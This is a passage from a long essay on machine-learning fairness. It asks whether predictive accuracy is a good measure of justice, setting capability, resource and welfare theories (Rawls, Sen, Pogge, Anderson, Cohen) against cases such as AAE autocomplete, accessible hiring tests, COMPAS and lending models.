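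One of her examples is a birth defect that affects only a person's appearance but leads others to shun them. The state could pay for plastic surgery. Other things equal, Anderson would prefer people to change their norms of acceptable appearance, because operating on the person suggests that the fault lies there. (She accepts that surgery may be the better option when the norms are too hard to shift.)

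Anderson thinks justice can require giving more resources to people who can't walk, because they may need wheelchairs and adapted vans to get around as well as others do. But what people can do also depends on social norms, public spaces and how others treat them, and a keyboard's accuracy affects very little of that. For example, a phone that predicts AAE perfectly doesn't help a job candidate whose interviewer hears AAE as bad English.

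### From resources to accuracy

Lundgard carries these objections over to machine learning by way of two traits that accuracy shares with resources. The argument has six steps.

1. A resource measure can be a single number, such as an income.
2. Resources are a means to what people want, not something they want for its own sake.
3. A single number lets anyone compare and rank people, which makes the measure public, but it leaves out much of their circumstances.
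4. Measuring means makes the measure insensitive, because people convert the same means into different lives.
5. Accuracy is also a single number, and also a means.
6. So accuracy is public but insensitive, and the capability theorists' objection to resources applies to it.

Lundgard claims only that accuracy resembles resources. Accuracy is closer to plain income than to Rawls's primary goods, so it is more open to the objection that it is insensitive to how people live. If even Rawls's long list of goods is insensitive in this way, a single narrow quantity should be more so.

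Rawls's followers have a practical reason to want to measure well-being with a single number. They cannot apply the Difference Principle without knowing who is worst off, and with several measures, one group may come last on income and another on health. Lundgard cites philosophers on both sides of the debate who agree that the principle needs a complete ranking. An engineer who trains a model to improve accuracy for the group with the highest error needs a complete ranking for the same reason.

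A table in the paper compares types of measure on whether they can be a single number, measure a means, are sensitive and are public. According to Lundgard, resource measures and the measures used in machine learning can be a single number, measure a means and are public, but are not sensitive. Capability measures get the opposite answers on the first three questions and "Yes?" on whether they are public. The question mark reflects a real doubt. A capability measure combines several indicators, possibly including written testimony, so it won't always rank one person above another, and whether it is public enough depends on how strict a standard we set. In the caption, Lundgard adds that welfare measures can be a single number and are sensitive, but don't measure a means and are not public.

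The answers for welfare weaken the third step. If welfare can be a single number and still be sensitive, then being a single number doesn't make a measure insensitive. It doesn't make a measure public either, because welfare fails on publicity. In the table, the measures that fail on sensitivity are exactly those that measure means. So the argument against accuracy has to rest on the fourth step, about means and conversion, and doesn't need the third.

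### Inaccessible tests and unwelcome words

In the first of Lundgard's two cases, a job platform such as LinkedIn or Indeed searches CVs for promising candidates and sends them timed tests. Lundgard charitably supposes that the platform tries to correct for past discrimination by sending more tests to candidates from legally protected groups and fewer to everyone else. Some of the candidates are blind and use a screen reader, which turns on-screen content into speech or braille. If the designers didn't make the tests compatible with screen readers, a blind candidate may be unable to complete them, or may lose time finding her way around the page. If each test sent counts as an opportunity, she has had more opportunities than a sighted candidate, even though she may really have had none.

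A human recruiter could consider a request for another test format. On an automated platform, the candidate may not notice how the test has put her at a disadvantage, and the employer has little incentive to check. Disabled adults in the US were already much less likely to have a job, with 19% in work in 2018 compared with 66% of other adults.

This is a convincing case against counting tests, but it isn't about accuracy. Suppose the platform also predicts who will pass, and screen-reader users nearly always fail because they can't open the test. A model that predicts failure for all of them will nearly always be right, and could easily be more accurate for blind candidates than for sighted ones. An engineer who then trained the model to improve results for the group with the lowest accuracy would concentrate on the sighted candidates.

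The second case does concern accuracy. Lundgard asks whether better predictions of AAE by the autocomplete model of Hashimoto and colleagues would be good for AAE speakers. People often regard varieties like AAE as "resistance vernaculars", which speakers use to subvert mainstream norms and show solidarity. Someone who values AAE for this reason may not want a phone company to supply it through autocomplete.

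This is a conjecture about AAE speakers. It is enough to show that accuracy fails the sensitivity criterion, but not that accuracy is a bad guide to well-being in practice.

It is also unclear whether the keyboard case supports the capability approach. Lundgard describes accuracy as a means to "an enjoyable text-messaging user experience", but enjoyment is a form of welfare. Pogge's *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who used food to distinguish the rival views. A follower of Rawls looks at a woman's food supply, a welfare theorist at the utility she gets from eating, and a capability theorist at how well nourished she is. With a keyboard, the equivalent of being well nourished might be the ability to write to friends in one's own words. An AAE speaker who dislikes the suggestions but ignores them has lost some enjoyment but perhaps no capability.

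Anderson's version of the capability approach suits the case better, because it doesn't depend on taste. Anderson (2010) argues in *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice* that only an objective measure can serve as a public standard of justice, which rules out happiness and satisfied preferences. In an example of an objective test from her earlier paper, deaf people object that everyone else has arranged communication in a way that leaves them out, and an outsider can confirm this without asking about anyone's preferences. On this approach, the question about the keyboard is whether its suggestions lower AAE speakers' standing with other people. Demeaning stereotypes might well do so, but suggestions that are merely annoying would not.

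Lundgard's third example, which appears only in a footnote, may be the clearest. Face recognition is often less accurate for minority groups. Improving it might help members of those groups unlock their phones, but it might also help the police watch people they already watch too closely. The same gain in accuracy can be good or bad for someone depending on who uses the system, and we can see this without guessing at anyone's feelings. But poor accuracy isn't much protection, because false matches can put innocent people under suspicion.

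### One number or many

A single number can reflect conversion. In the dictation example, an auditor could report finished words per minute, counting the time spent on corrections. The figure would be 75 for the man and about 29 for the woman. Anyone could check it with a stopwatch, and it captures the difference that accuracy missed.

Pogge defends resource measures, but he thinks they should account for some differences in people's circumstances. Somebody who earns $900 a month selling fast food in San Diego is better off than somebody who earns $910 for the same job in Alaska, because the worker in Alaska has to spend more on clothing and heating. Pogge admits that Rawls's theory overlooks this. He would subtract the resources people ordinarily need in order to enjoy the rest, and give more weight to goods that matter more to standard human needs, but he would not adjust for each person's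 particular needs. He thinks whether to make that adjustment is the real disagreement between resource and capability theorists, and that Sen exaggerates the others.

By this criterion, an auditor who adjusted accuracy for noise in the workplace would still be measuring resources, but one who adjusted it for a particular user's inability to type would be measuring capabilities. There may be an exception, because Pogge lets a resource theorist take account of people's different abilities when unequal access to resources produced them, as when poor childhood nutrition stunts someone's growth. The woman's inability to type may have no such cause, but if corrections by voice take 15 seconds only because the company spent nothing on designing them, a resource theorist might attribute her slowness to unequal investment.

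Sen didn't rule out measuring capabilities with a single number. In his 1979 lecture, he conceded that capabilities would themselves need an index, that constructing one was a serious problem, and that the weights would depend on a society's conventions. Martha Nussbaum, the other leading capability theorist, holds that capabilities are plural and that no single quantity can represent them all. Lundgard sides with her in the table, but the procedure he later outlines for building a capability measure lets a developer average the indicators into one number.

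A long list of indicators can also be insensitive to how people live. An audit might report accuracy, false positive rates, false negative rates and calibration for every group without describing what anybody did with the predictions. Lundgard agrees that adding indicators isn't enough, and that the indicators have to track what people are able to do.

Even then, a lot depends on who chooses the capabilities. Pogge points out that a list based on the standard needs of men could miss the disadvantages of women. One of Lundgard's own suggestions has a similar gap. He would count candidates as able to complete an employment test if they submit it without reporting difficulties. A blind candidate who struggled but kept quiet for fear of revealing her disability would count as having had no trouble.

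### Whether anyone can have accuracy

Lundgard concedes that it is "not entirely clear" whether accuracy is something people can possess or use. He falls back on the claim that accuracy can improve or diminish people's well-being, which is too weak because an earthquake can do that too.

Pogge's broad idea of a resource is more helpful. He counts safe streets and a healthy environment among people's resources, although nobody owns them, because he is interested in what people have access to. A speech recogniser that works well for a person's accent is plausibly a resource for that person in this sense. A risk score such as COMPAS is harder to count as one, because if it is a resource for anyone, it is a resource for the judge rather than the defendant.

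But the objection to accuracy doesn't depend on whether accuracy is a resource. If it isn't one, Lundgard can't condemn it for being like income, and Hashimoto and colleagues can't defend it as a good to be shared. A more direct argument, which doesn't rely on the likeness to income, is that accuracy leaves out what happens to people because of the predictions, unless the label happens to record it.

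### Giving some groups more

A resource theorist's obvious answer to the dictation example is to keep accuracy as the measure and change the rule for distributing it. If the woman needs nearly 99% accuracy to do what the man does with 90%, the developer should aim to give people who correct by voice 99%.

Lundgard considers this answer for resources in general and rejects it. Extra resources may not be enough to overcome a barrier, or an employer may refuse to allow the changes those resources would pay for. Stigma and segregation aren't shortages of resources. Lundgard also worries that a bonus for disabled people may demean them by implying that they are pitiful or that their disability is a loss that society can compensate.

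The worry that help can express pity hardly applies to accuracy. A cash bonus can look like charity, but few people would feel demeaned by dictation software that transcribed their speech correctly.

The point about barriers is much stronger. The platform in Lundgard's case has already changed the rule in the blind candidate's favour, but ten tests that she can't open are no better than one. If AAE speakers do find the suggested words insulting, they will be insulted more often under a rule that gives them more correct suggestions. Accuracy also has an upper limit of 100%, while money has none. If the woman had needed 100 seconds to speak her message instead of 60, she would have been slower than the man with his ten mistakes even with perfect recognition.

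But in many cases a group benefits from accuracy, only less than others do. Giving that group more accuracy is then a sensible remedy, and Lundgard is too quick to dismiss it. Anderson, whose work he relies on, says that people who convert resources less well are entitled to different amounts of them.

It is hard to know how much more accuracy to give. The target of nearly 99% came from timing the corrections, and nobody could have worked it out from the accuracy figures. A developer who changes the rule in this way has to find out how different people convert accuracy into well-being before setting the targets. The developer then adjusts accuracy and uses a different measure to check whether the adjustment worked. Capability theorists recommend the same approach for resources generally. A society can't hand out capabilities directly, so it reallocates resources and measures what people can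 do with them.

A resource theorist could instead redescribe the good, arguing that a test a candidate can't open is arguably a different good from one she can open, so the platform has treated the candidates unequally even in terms of resources. Pogge would probably argue this way, since he says that a resource criterion should judge institutions by how they actually work, and he criticises job requirements that look neutral but make it harder for women to qualify. Lundgard anticipates this argument and replies that the standard objection will apply to whatever resource the theorist names next. That is true unless the description of the resource includes what this particular person can do with it, in which case the two sides barely disagree.

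Pogge also complains that capability theorists win too easily, by comparing a plausible version of their own view with a crude resource measure such as average income. A count of tests is about as crude, so the hiring case discredits the count but does little to weaken a careful resource theory. Lundgard comes close to accepting this. He declines to conclude from the two cases that Rawls's theory is flawed, and says only that engineers have misapplied it. They took the Difference Principle without the principles that Rawls ranked above it, and applied it to a much narrower good than he intended.

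### The flute that three children made

Even if conversion varies as much as Sen thought, it may not follow that justice should be concerned with capabilities. In *Capabilities versus Resources*, Kelleher (2013) defends a role for capabilities but thinks that neither of Sen's main arguments is decisive. A defender of resources can agree that the disabled man is at a disadvantage and still deny that distributive justice requires anyone to correct it. Helping him might instead be a duty of humanity or solidarity.

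Kelleher answers the charge of fetishism with an example about three children who have made a flute together. It seems fair for them to share it equally, even though only one of them can play and she will get far more out of her turns. Each child has a claim because each helped to make the flute. The flute therefore seems to be the right thing to share, even though it is only a means.

People whose messages trained a keyboard could make a similar claim. They helped produce its accuracy, so they might ask for an equal share of it, however they use it. But this argument is weakest for the people whom worst-group training is supposed to protect. If a company never collected a group's messages, the group's members contributed nothing to the keyboard and have no such claim. Kelleher considers the argument from contribution incomplete and thinks justice should also take some account of certain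 capabilities, such as the ability to take part in democratic self-government.

On either defence, people with equal resources can still be unequally well off. The resource theorist holds that this inequality is not a proper basis for claims that people can enforce against each other. One reason is that such claims can burden the people who have to meet them, and those people may reasonably want a standard they can check.

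## The case for a public measure, even an insensitive one

People in a free society will probably never agree on what makes a life go well. A monk, a surfer and a mother of five may each think the other two are wrong about what matters, and an official who ranked their well-being would have to favor some of their views over others. But all three live under the same laws and taxes, and each can claim a fair share of what their society produces. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), looked for a way to compare citizens' shares that all of them could accept.

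Rawls proposed to compare people only by primary goods, such as income, liberties and opportunities, which everyone normally needs to carry out their plans, whatever those plans are. He thought this was the most feasible way to get a "publicly recognized objective and common measure". He saw no prospect of similar agreement on how to estimate happiness, let alone on how much each person's plan is worth.

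Rawls defended comparing people's primary goods against the objection that we should compare satisfaction instead, since people only want the goods for the satisfaction they bring. He replied that his theory "does not look behind the use which persons make" of their rights and opportunities. He assumed that adults can adjust their aims to their means, so someone who has set his heart on a yacht has no claim to more than someone who is happy with a canoe. In the preface to the revised edition, he added that primary goods are defined by what people need as citizens, not by what they prefer, so he wasn't offering them as an easy way to estimate happiness.

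Rawls's argument therefore requires a measure that people can check and that tracks something they need whatever else they want. Being checkable is not enough, since people can check height and nobody thinks that justice is about height. People can also check predictive accuracy. It tracks such a need for people who use dictation software, but not for defendants with a risk score.

A developer can't fill this gap by asking users which measure they like best. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) considers drawing up the list of primary goods by averaging what people with the society's various religious and moral views would want. He rejects this method because it would make justice a bargain between whichever groups happened to exist. For Rawls, the list has to come from an idea of what free and equal citizens need, and fairness researchers have rarely tried to derive accuracy from such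 an idea.

### Finding out who is worst off

Pogge is among the philosophers who think the Difference Principle needs a complete ranking. In a passage Lundgard quotes, Pogge asks for "not merely a partial ordinal ranking, but a complete interval ranking". A partial ranking leaves some pairs of people unranked. An ordinal ranking puts people in order, and an interval ranking also gives the distances between them.

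Suppose a speech recogniser is 70%, 80% and 90% accurate for three groups. Accuracy gives a complete ranking, with ten points between neighbouring groups. Suppose an auditor instead checks whether people can use the software to write letters and to follow phone calls through live captions, and finds that the first group can only write letters, the second can only follow calls, and the third can do both. The third group is clearly the best off, but an engineer who has to start with the worst-off group has no way to choose between the other two.

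Rawls required less of a measure than Pogge does. He argued that once we have identified the least advantaged, we only need to know whether a change makes them better or worse off, not how far below everyone else they are. If a new version of the recogniser raises the lowest group's accuracy from 70% to 75%, his principle favours it, whether that improvement is great or trivial. Rawls seems to be right about his own principle, but distances matter for rules that weigh one group's gains against another's losses, such as Lazar and Stone's, which depends on whether the advantaged would lose disproportionately.

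Different rules also need comparisons of different scope. Pogge distinguishes three complaints: that institutions leave some people worse off than others, worse off than anyone would be under some feasible alternative, or below an acceptable threshold. The first only requires comparing people under one arrangement, while the second also requires comparing them across alternative arrangements, and the third across whole societies. Accuracy is well suited to the first two, because an auditor can run two versions of a system on the same test set and compare every group. It is less suited to thresholds. A rule that every product must be 90% accurate for every group means little if one company tests on clear studio recordings and another on calls from a busy street.

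Capabilities are harder to compare even in the first way. Lundgard cites the philosopher Erin Kelly for the argument that only an insensitive measure can be a public standard, meaning one that applies in the same way to different people in different circumstances, as the metric system does for scientists. Lundgard also attributes to Pogge the worry that comparisons become unclear when the measure varies with people's circumstances. For example, two careful auditors could keep disagreeing about whether a deaf woman who chats easily with her family in sign language, but can't phone her bank, is better able to communicate than a hearing man with a severe stammer. They would quickly agree on how accurately a recogniser transcribed each person.

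But some capabilities are easy to check. Anyone with a screen reader can test whether a blind candidate can open an employment test. In a case like this, Anderson is surely right that a capability can serve as a public standard. The argument that capabilities are murky is much stronger against broad ones, such as the ability to communicate, than against narrow ones.

### What it costs to know more

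Collecting the extra information that a sensitive measure requires can also intrude on people's privacy. To learn whether a keyboard's suggestions insult AAE speakers, a company would have to find out which of its users speak AAE and then ask about, or read, their private messages. To learn how dictation errors harm people, it would have to ask about their disabilities. Making the measure public worsens the intrusion, because more strangers have to see this information to verify it.

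Pogge also worries that a capability standard may stigmatise people who are naturally less well endowed, and Anderson takes up this worry in her reply to him. If people are entitled to more because their bodies or minds work less well, they may have to prove this to get it, whereas someone who claims more because of a low income only has to show her payslip.

These worries are serious for a state that decides what each person is owed, but less so for a fairness audit, which usually compares group averages. An auditor can pay a few hundred volunteers to describe how a keyboard affects them and publish the averages, without reading anyone else's messages. Accuracy audits also raise privacy concerns, because comparing accuracy across racial groups requires knowing the race of the people in the test data. So privacy is a reason to prefer accuracy when the alternative is to monitor all users,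 but only a weak one when the alternative is a survey.

### Leaving disability to other institutions

Defenders of resources also think that a society can help the disabled man in Sen's example without changing the measure. In Rawls's theory, comparing incomes comes last. Lowry (2018) describes the theory as first securing people's basic liberties, by guaranteeing them equally, and then giving those liberties worth through the fair value of political liberties (roughly, that citizens have a fair chance of influencing politics whatever their wealth), fair equality of opportunity, and the Difference Principle. A blind citizen therefore has a claim to vote, and to compete for jobs on fair terms, before anyone considers how much money she has.

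Rawls at first set such hard cases aside, but he later answered Sen by treating two kinds of case differently. In the first, people differ in talent but all have the minimum abilities needed to take full part in society. Schools and fair competition for jobs deal with these differences, so no official has to measure anyone's capabilities, which Rawls doubted was workable. In the second, illness or an accident puts people below the minimum for a time. Legislators, who know how common each illness is and what treatment costs, should then fund care, giving priority to treatment that returns people to ordinary life.

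The measure can stay the same through all this because Rawls applied it to what people can expect over a whole life. Two women of 20 may have the same entitlement to medical care, and so equal shares in advance, although one will later need a $100,000 operation and the other will hardly see a doctor.

This works well for a broken leg. It is less convincing for a woman who was born blind, since she never faced the same odds as everyone else. Rawls also left out people with disabilities so severe that they could never take a normal part in social cooperation. He didn't think that society had a general duty to "even out handicaps", although he expected his principles to do so in part. Pogge notes that the poorly endowed would do much better under these principles than they have historically.

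A software company could give the same answer, reporting accuracy for each group and leaving other harms to other institutions. This is only reasonable if those institutions exist. For a US job platform, they do to some extent. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 prohibits discrimination against disabled people in employment and in services open to the public. Lundgard mentions that Domino's Pizza asked the Supreme Court in 2019 to rule that its website didn't have to be accessible to blind customers, and the court declined to hear the case. A blind candidate who can't open a test therefore has some legal grounds for complaint, so an accuracy audit doesn't have to catch the problem. But the law hasn't worked nearly well enough. Lundgard reports a huge employment gap between disabled and other adults in 2018, 28 years after the Act passed.

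A defendant with a wrong risk score at least has a lawyer and a right of appeal. An AAE speaker whose phone keeps offering demeaning suggestions probably has no similar recourse. Nobody has a legal right to inoffensive autocomplete, and if the company looks only at accuracy, no one is responsible for the insult. Rawls could accept an insensitive measure because his theory included many other protections. Engineers who borrow the measure usually have to rely on whatever protections already exist.

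### What publicity limits

Even if publicity is a good reason to use a measure, it may not be a reason to believe what the measure implies about who is worse off. Andrew Williams and G. A. Cohen disagreed about a similar point in a debate over high pay. Williams (2009), in *Justícia, incentius i constructivisme*, illustrates the debate with three ways a society might reward three groups of workers.

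| Arrangement | Worst paid | Middle | Best paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Higher pay to attract talented workers | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Talented workers accept less out of a commitment to equality | 400 | 450 | 500 |

The Difference Principle seems to justify the second arrangement, because the worst paid get twice what they would under equal pay. Cohen objected that they get only 200 because talented people hold out for 800. If the talented really accepted the principle, they would work just as hard for 500, and the worst paid would get 400.

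Rawls's defenders answer that the principle applies to institutions, such as the tax system, and not to anyone's choice of job. Cohen thought this left them with a dilemma. If institutions matter because they deeply affect people's lives, then the career choices of talented people matter for the same reason. If only laws backed by force count, the restriction is arbitrary and also puts injustice within families beyond criticism.

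Williams draws the line in a third way, based on publicity. Suppose a surgeon says she won't work for less than 800. To know whether she is behaving unjustly, we would have to know whether her job is so unpleasant that 500 would leave her worse off than other people, or whether she would find it too hard to keep up the same effort for 500. Nobody can verify her answers by methods that everyone shares. Williams argues that principles of social justice are supposed to let people cooperate on known terms, so they should cover only conduct that others can check. They can still cover family life, because it is much easier to see whether a couple follow a norm of sharing the housework.

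Cohen replied by distinguishing fundamental principles of justice from "rules of regulation", which we adopt for their effects. It makes sense to choose rules that people can check. But he argued that the difficulty of checking something comes from our own limited information and can't change what justice is. Similarly, a 30 mph speed limit is a good rule partly because cameras can enforce it, but a driver doing 29 past a school in thick fog is still driving dangerously.

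Equal accuracy could be a rule of this kind. A regulator might require it because outsiders can recompute the figures and companies would struggle to fudge them, and it might be the best rule available. On Cohen's view, two groups with equal accuracy could still differ in well-being. If one of them puts up with a stream of humiliating suggestions, it is worse off, even if no auditor could prove it.

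In reply, Williams accepts that Rawls's principles aren't fundamental in Cohen's sense, since they depend on facts about what people can know, but he denies that they are merely devices for achieving something else. Rawls was a constructivist about justice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* explains, constructivists want to say why particular facts make an institution just or unjust. For Rawls, the relevant facts are those picked out by principles people would choose under fair conditions. He thought these people would leave out facts that are hard to obtain or assess, and would accept a rougher standard because citizens could understand it and would willingly comply with it. He named the use of primary goods as one result of these limits, so the argument applies to measures as well as salaries.

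Even if Williams is right, it doesn't follow that accuracy measures well-being. He allows that it may in some sense be unjust that some people can see and others are blind, even if nobody could detect or prevent the difference. He only denies that Rawls's theory is about justice in that sense. Rawls also said that facts excluded from social justice may still be good reasons elsewhere. So a defender of publicity can say that the humiliated users' humiliation gives them no claim of social justice, but can't say that they are doing as well as everyone else.

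Williams's test also probably would not exclude the humiliation. The surgeon has a strong incentive to exaggerate how much she dislikes her job, but a keyboard user gains almost nothing by lying in an anonymous survey, and other researchers can repeat the survey.

Publicity may not explain why Rawls's principles don't cover career choices. *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) defends the same limit by arguing that some duties of justice hold only when other people do their part. For example, a surgeon may not owe it to her colleagues to accept 500 when they all take 800. This argument doesn't depend on what anyone can check, so it doesn't support choosing a measure because it is easy to check.

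### One product and a whole society

Rawls's reasons for wanting a public measure may not apply to software at all, since someone who dislikes a keyboard can install another one. He called the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, the primary subject of justice because its effects are so deep and are present from birth. *Justice as Fairness* adds that people normally enter this structure by being born and leave it by dying, and that the state can force them to obey. Rawls distinguished it from voluntary associations, where other values apply. In *Social unity and primary goods*, a 1982 essay, he presented comparisons of primary goods as suited to "the special but fundamental case of political and social justice".

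Rawls also warned against comparing people in very narrow positions. If we considered the claims of farmers, then of dairy farmers and wheat farmers, and so on for every occupation, we would never finish. He thought free trade could be justified if it was better for equal citizens or for the least advantaged, even though workers in a particular industry may lose from it. People whose accents a particular speech recogniser handles badly are in much the same position as those workers, since they lose out in one respect but may be rich. One way Rawls suggested to identify the least advantaged was to count everybody with less than half the median income and wealth, which doesn't depend on how well any product works for them.

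If this objection is right, developers can't cite Rawls to support either raising accuracy for the worst-served group or using an insensitive measure. He wanted a standard that everyone could check because the state uses force on people who disagree with one another and can't leave. If a company's customers can leave, it can judge its keyboard by something harder to check, such as whether people enjoy using it.

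Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has argued that the basic structure of society now includes AI systems. When courts, welfare offices and other major institutions rely on these systems, he thinks, the systems help determine people's rights and opportunities, so principles of justice apply to them too. They must then be open to public justification, which means that citizens should be able to find out how they work and the reasons for using them. This requirement conflicts with the habit of treating training data and algorithms as trade secrets. It could require public audits of systems that governments use, and of private systems that provide something like a public service.

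On this view, how a system is used matters more than how it works. COMPAS belongs to the basic structure because courts use it on people who can't refuse, while a phone keyboard probably falls outside it. A hiring platform is harder to classify. It is a private business, but if most employers in a city use the same one, a candidate it treats badly may have nowhere else to apply.

Gabriel's argument restores the case for publicity where the stakes are highest, but it supports accuracy less than one might expect, because an accuracy figure is public only if outsiders can get the data. Angwin and colleagues could test COMPAS because they obtained risk scores and criminal records from a county in Florida. When a company reports 80% accuracy on a private test set, the public has to trust the company, just as it would if the company reported that its users were happy.

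Justification also takes more than a figure that people can recompute. Suppose a court tells a defendant that his risk score is equally accurate for every racial group, and he confirms it. He can still ask why the score predicts arrests when the court is concerned with crimes, and why a correct prediction about most people with his score is enough reason to lock him up. Someone has to answer those questions, and the accuracy figure doesn't help much with either.

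## The case for measuring welfare instead of accuracy

A defendant cares whether a risk score will keep him in jail, and a patient cares whether a scan will miss her tumour. Neither has much reason to care what share of a system's predictions is correct. Evaluators could instead measure how predictions affect people, by putting a value on each outcome and adding up the values for each group. Economists have long compared policies this way, and some fairness researchers have adopted their methods.

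### Putting a price on each mistake

In the earlier example, Groups A and B both have 80% accuracy, but Group A has 10 mistakes of each kind, while Group B has 2 false positives and 18 false negatives. Suppose the system screens for a disease. A false positive leads to an unnecessary second test, which does the patient 1 unit of harm, and a false negative leads to late treatment, which does 5. The total harm is then 10 × 5 + 10 × 1 = 60 for Group A and 18 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 92 for Group B.

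| Cost of a false negative | Cost of a false positive | Group A loses | Group B loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 92 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 28 |

The groups are equal only in the middle row, where both types of mistake are equally harmful. Comparing the groups' accuracy amounts to assuming equal harm in every case.

The harm from a mistake can also differ between groups. If people in Group A live far from a hospital, a missed diagnosis might lower their welfare by 10 instead of 5. Group A then loses 110 and is worse off than Group B, although the system's mistakes haven't changed.

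Someone has to choose how heavily to weight each kind of error, because the test data don't contain these weights. A hospital that pays for the second tests may want to give false positives a high weight, while patients may care much more about missed cases. An auditor can partly avoid the dispute by trying a range of weights. If the weights are the same for both groups, Group B is worse off whenever a false negative counts more than a false positive. People who weight a false negative twice as heavily and people who weight it 50 times as heavily can therefore agree on this, though they will still disagree about how much to spend on fixing the problem.

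A system designed without any thought about welfare still fits some view of whose welfare matters. Hu and Chen (2019) prove in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that for any set of decisions made by a system trained to minimise its errors, there are weights on people's welfare under which a social planner would have made the same decisions. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to what they gain from a favourable decision. For example, if a loan does twice as much good for a poor applicant as for a rich one, the poor applicant's implied weight is half the rich applicant's.

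### Choosing a system without knowing who you will be

Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, turned this approach into a way of training models. They start with a benefit function $b(y, \hat{y})$, which gives the benefit to a person whose true label is $y$ when the model predicts $\hat{y}$. The benefit is high if the prediction is better than the person deserves and low if it is worse. They then raise each person's benefit to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and take the average over all $n$ people:

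$$U(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b(y_i, h(x_i))^{\alpha}$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for person $i$. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, the function is concave, so an extra unit of benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. With $\alpha = 0.5$, raising a person's benefit from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.71 to their term in the sum, while raising it from 1 to 1.5 adds 0.22. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more priority to people with little. In a version of the formula that allows negative $\alpha$, only the worst-off person matters as $\alpha$ approaches negative infinity, as in minimax fairness.

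They justify the formula by Rawls's veil of ignorance, arguing that an engineer should pick the model a cautious person would choose without knowing which of the affected people they would be. Suppose one model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Most people would choose the second if they didn't know who they would be, because four of the five do much better under it and the other loses almost nothing. The formula also ranks the second model higher, at 1.00 compared with 0.89 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, whereas a rule based only on equality favours the first.

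This version of the veil is closer to the economist John Harsanyi's than to Rawls's, because Harsanyi treated ignorance as an equal chance of being anyone. Sen notes that Rawls expected people behind the veil would not maximise the sum of utility. The thought experiment therefore supports taking an average only for someone who already accepts Harsanyi's version.

In training, the engineer minimises the model's loss $L$ while keeping welfare above a floor $\tau$:

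$$\min_{h} L(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(h) \ge \tau$$

The engineer still has to include prediction loss in the optimisation problem. If the engineer maximised welfare alone, the best model would give everyone the favourable prediction, so a court would release every defendant and a bank would approve every loan. The welfare formula counts only the people the model makes predictions about. It leaves out victims of crime and the bank's depositors, so accuracy has to serve as a proxy for their interests.

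Heidari and colleagues tested the method on the COMPAS data and on a data set about neighbourhood crime. As they raised the floor or lowered $\alpha$, accuracy fell and benefits became more equal. The racial gap in how often people got a worse prediction than they deserved also shrank, reaching zero only when nobody got such a prediction. The models did this largely by adding a constant to everyone's prediction. In the COMPAS model, being male at first counted against a defendant, but it counted in his favour once the floor was high enough. A judge might reasonably object to closing the racial gap by rating nearly everyone as safe.

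For COMPAS, they set the benefit at 0 for a defendant with an undeserved bad prediction, 1 for any correct prediction, and 1.5 for an undeserved good one. If a flag leads to detention, these values give Group A an average benefit of 0.95 and Group B 1.07. Group A should have the lower average, since the system wrongly detains more people in that group.

But the values also give a correctly detained defendant the same benefit as a correctly released one, and it is hard to believe the two are equally well off. Heidari and colleagues' rules would let an engineer lower the value for the correctly detained defendant, but it would have to stay above the value for a wrongly detained defendant, who may spend just as long in the same jail. Their benefit function measures whether people get what they deserve according to the label. When the label is a new arrest, a man whom the police would have arrested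 by mistake counts as deserving his high risk score. An evaluation of welfare in the ordinary sense would start from what detention does to people, whether or not the prediction was correct.

### Fairness rules that make people worse off

Measuring outcomes also lets researchers check whether the usual fairness rules help the people they are supposed to help. Hu and Chen did this by defining a group's welfare as the share of its members who get a positive label, such as a loan approval. A fairness constraint limits the gap between groups on some statistic, and a tighter constraint allows a smaller gap. Suppose a bank approves 60% of one group and 40% of another. If a tighter constraint leads it to approve 58% and 39%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 19, but the welfare of both groups falls.

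Hu and Chen prove that losses like these can happen, using a support vector machine, a classifier that separates positive from negative cases with a flat boundary. As the fairness constraint tightens, people's labels flip at particular points. If the first person affected loses a positive label, that person's group is worse off, the other group is no better off, and the classifier's loss has gone up. Over some ranges, tightening the constraint changes nobody's label, so the fairness measure improves while every decision stays the same. In a standard US census dataset, with men and women as the groups, they found stricter settings that were worse for some parties and better for none. An engineer who always prefers the "fairer" classifier will therefore sometimes violate the Pareto principle, which forbids choosing an option when another is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

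The proof requires a constraint strict enough to change the classifier, and it shows only that tightening it can do harm, not that it usually does. Hu and Chen studied a proxy for equal rates of positive labels rather than equal accuracy, although they expect similar trouble with other constraints. They also assume that a positive label is good for everyone who gets it, which is plausible for a job offer but not for a loan that the borrower can't repay.

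*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption. In its model, a bank lends to people above some credit score. Repaying the loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score, and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank needs a higher chance to avoid losing money, because a default costs it the money it lent and a repayment earns it only the interest. If a default costs four times what a repayment earns, the bank breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment.

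So the bank would turn down people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, even though they would gain from a loan. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend more can help them, but it can also lead the bank to lend to people who should expect to be worse off with a loan. In one hypothetical disadvantaged group, 20% of people are 90% likely to repay, 30% are 70% likely, and 50% are only 40% likely.

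| Share of the group that gets loans | Chance of repayment for the last people added | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 50% | 70% | +12.75 |
| 80% | 40% | −5.25 |

A bank might maximize its profit by lending to 20% of a disadvantaged group, even though lending to 50% would raise the group's average credit score the most. If the bank lent to 80% of a richer group and had to match that rate, the disadvantaged group's average score would fall.

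This rule of equal lending rates is called demographic parity. Liu and colleagues show that it lowers the disadvantaged group's average score under two conditions. First, lending to that group at the rate the bank would choose for the other group must be harmful. Second, the group must be a small enough part of the population, because a bank with few disadvantaged customers would rather make bad loans to them than turn away good customers in the larger group.

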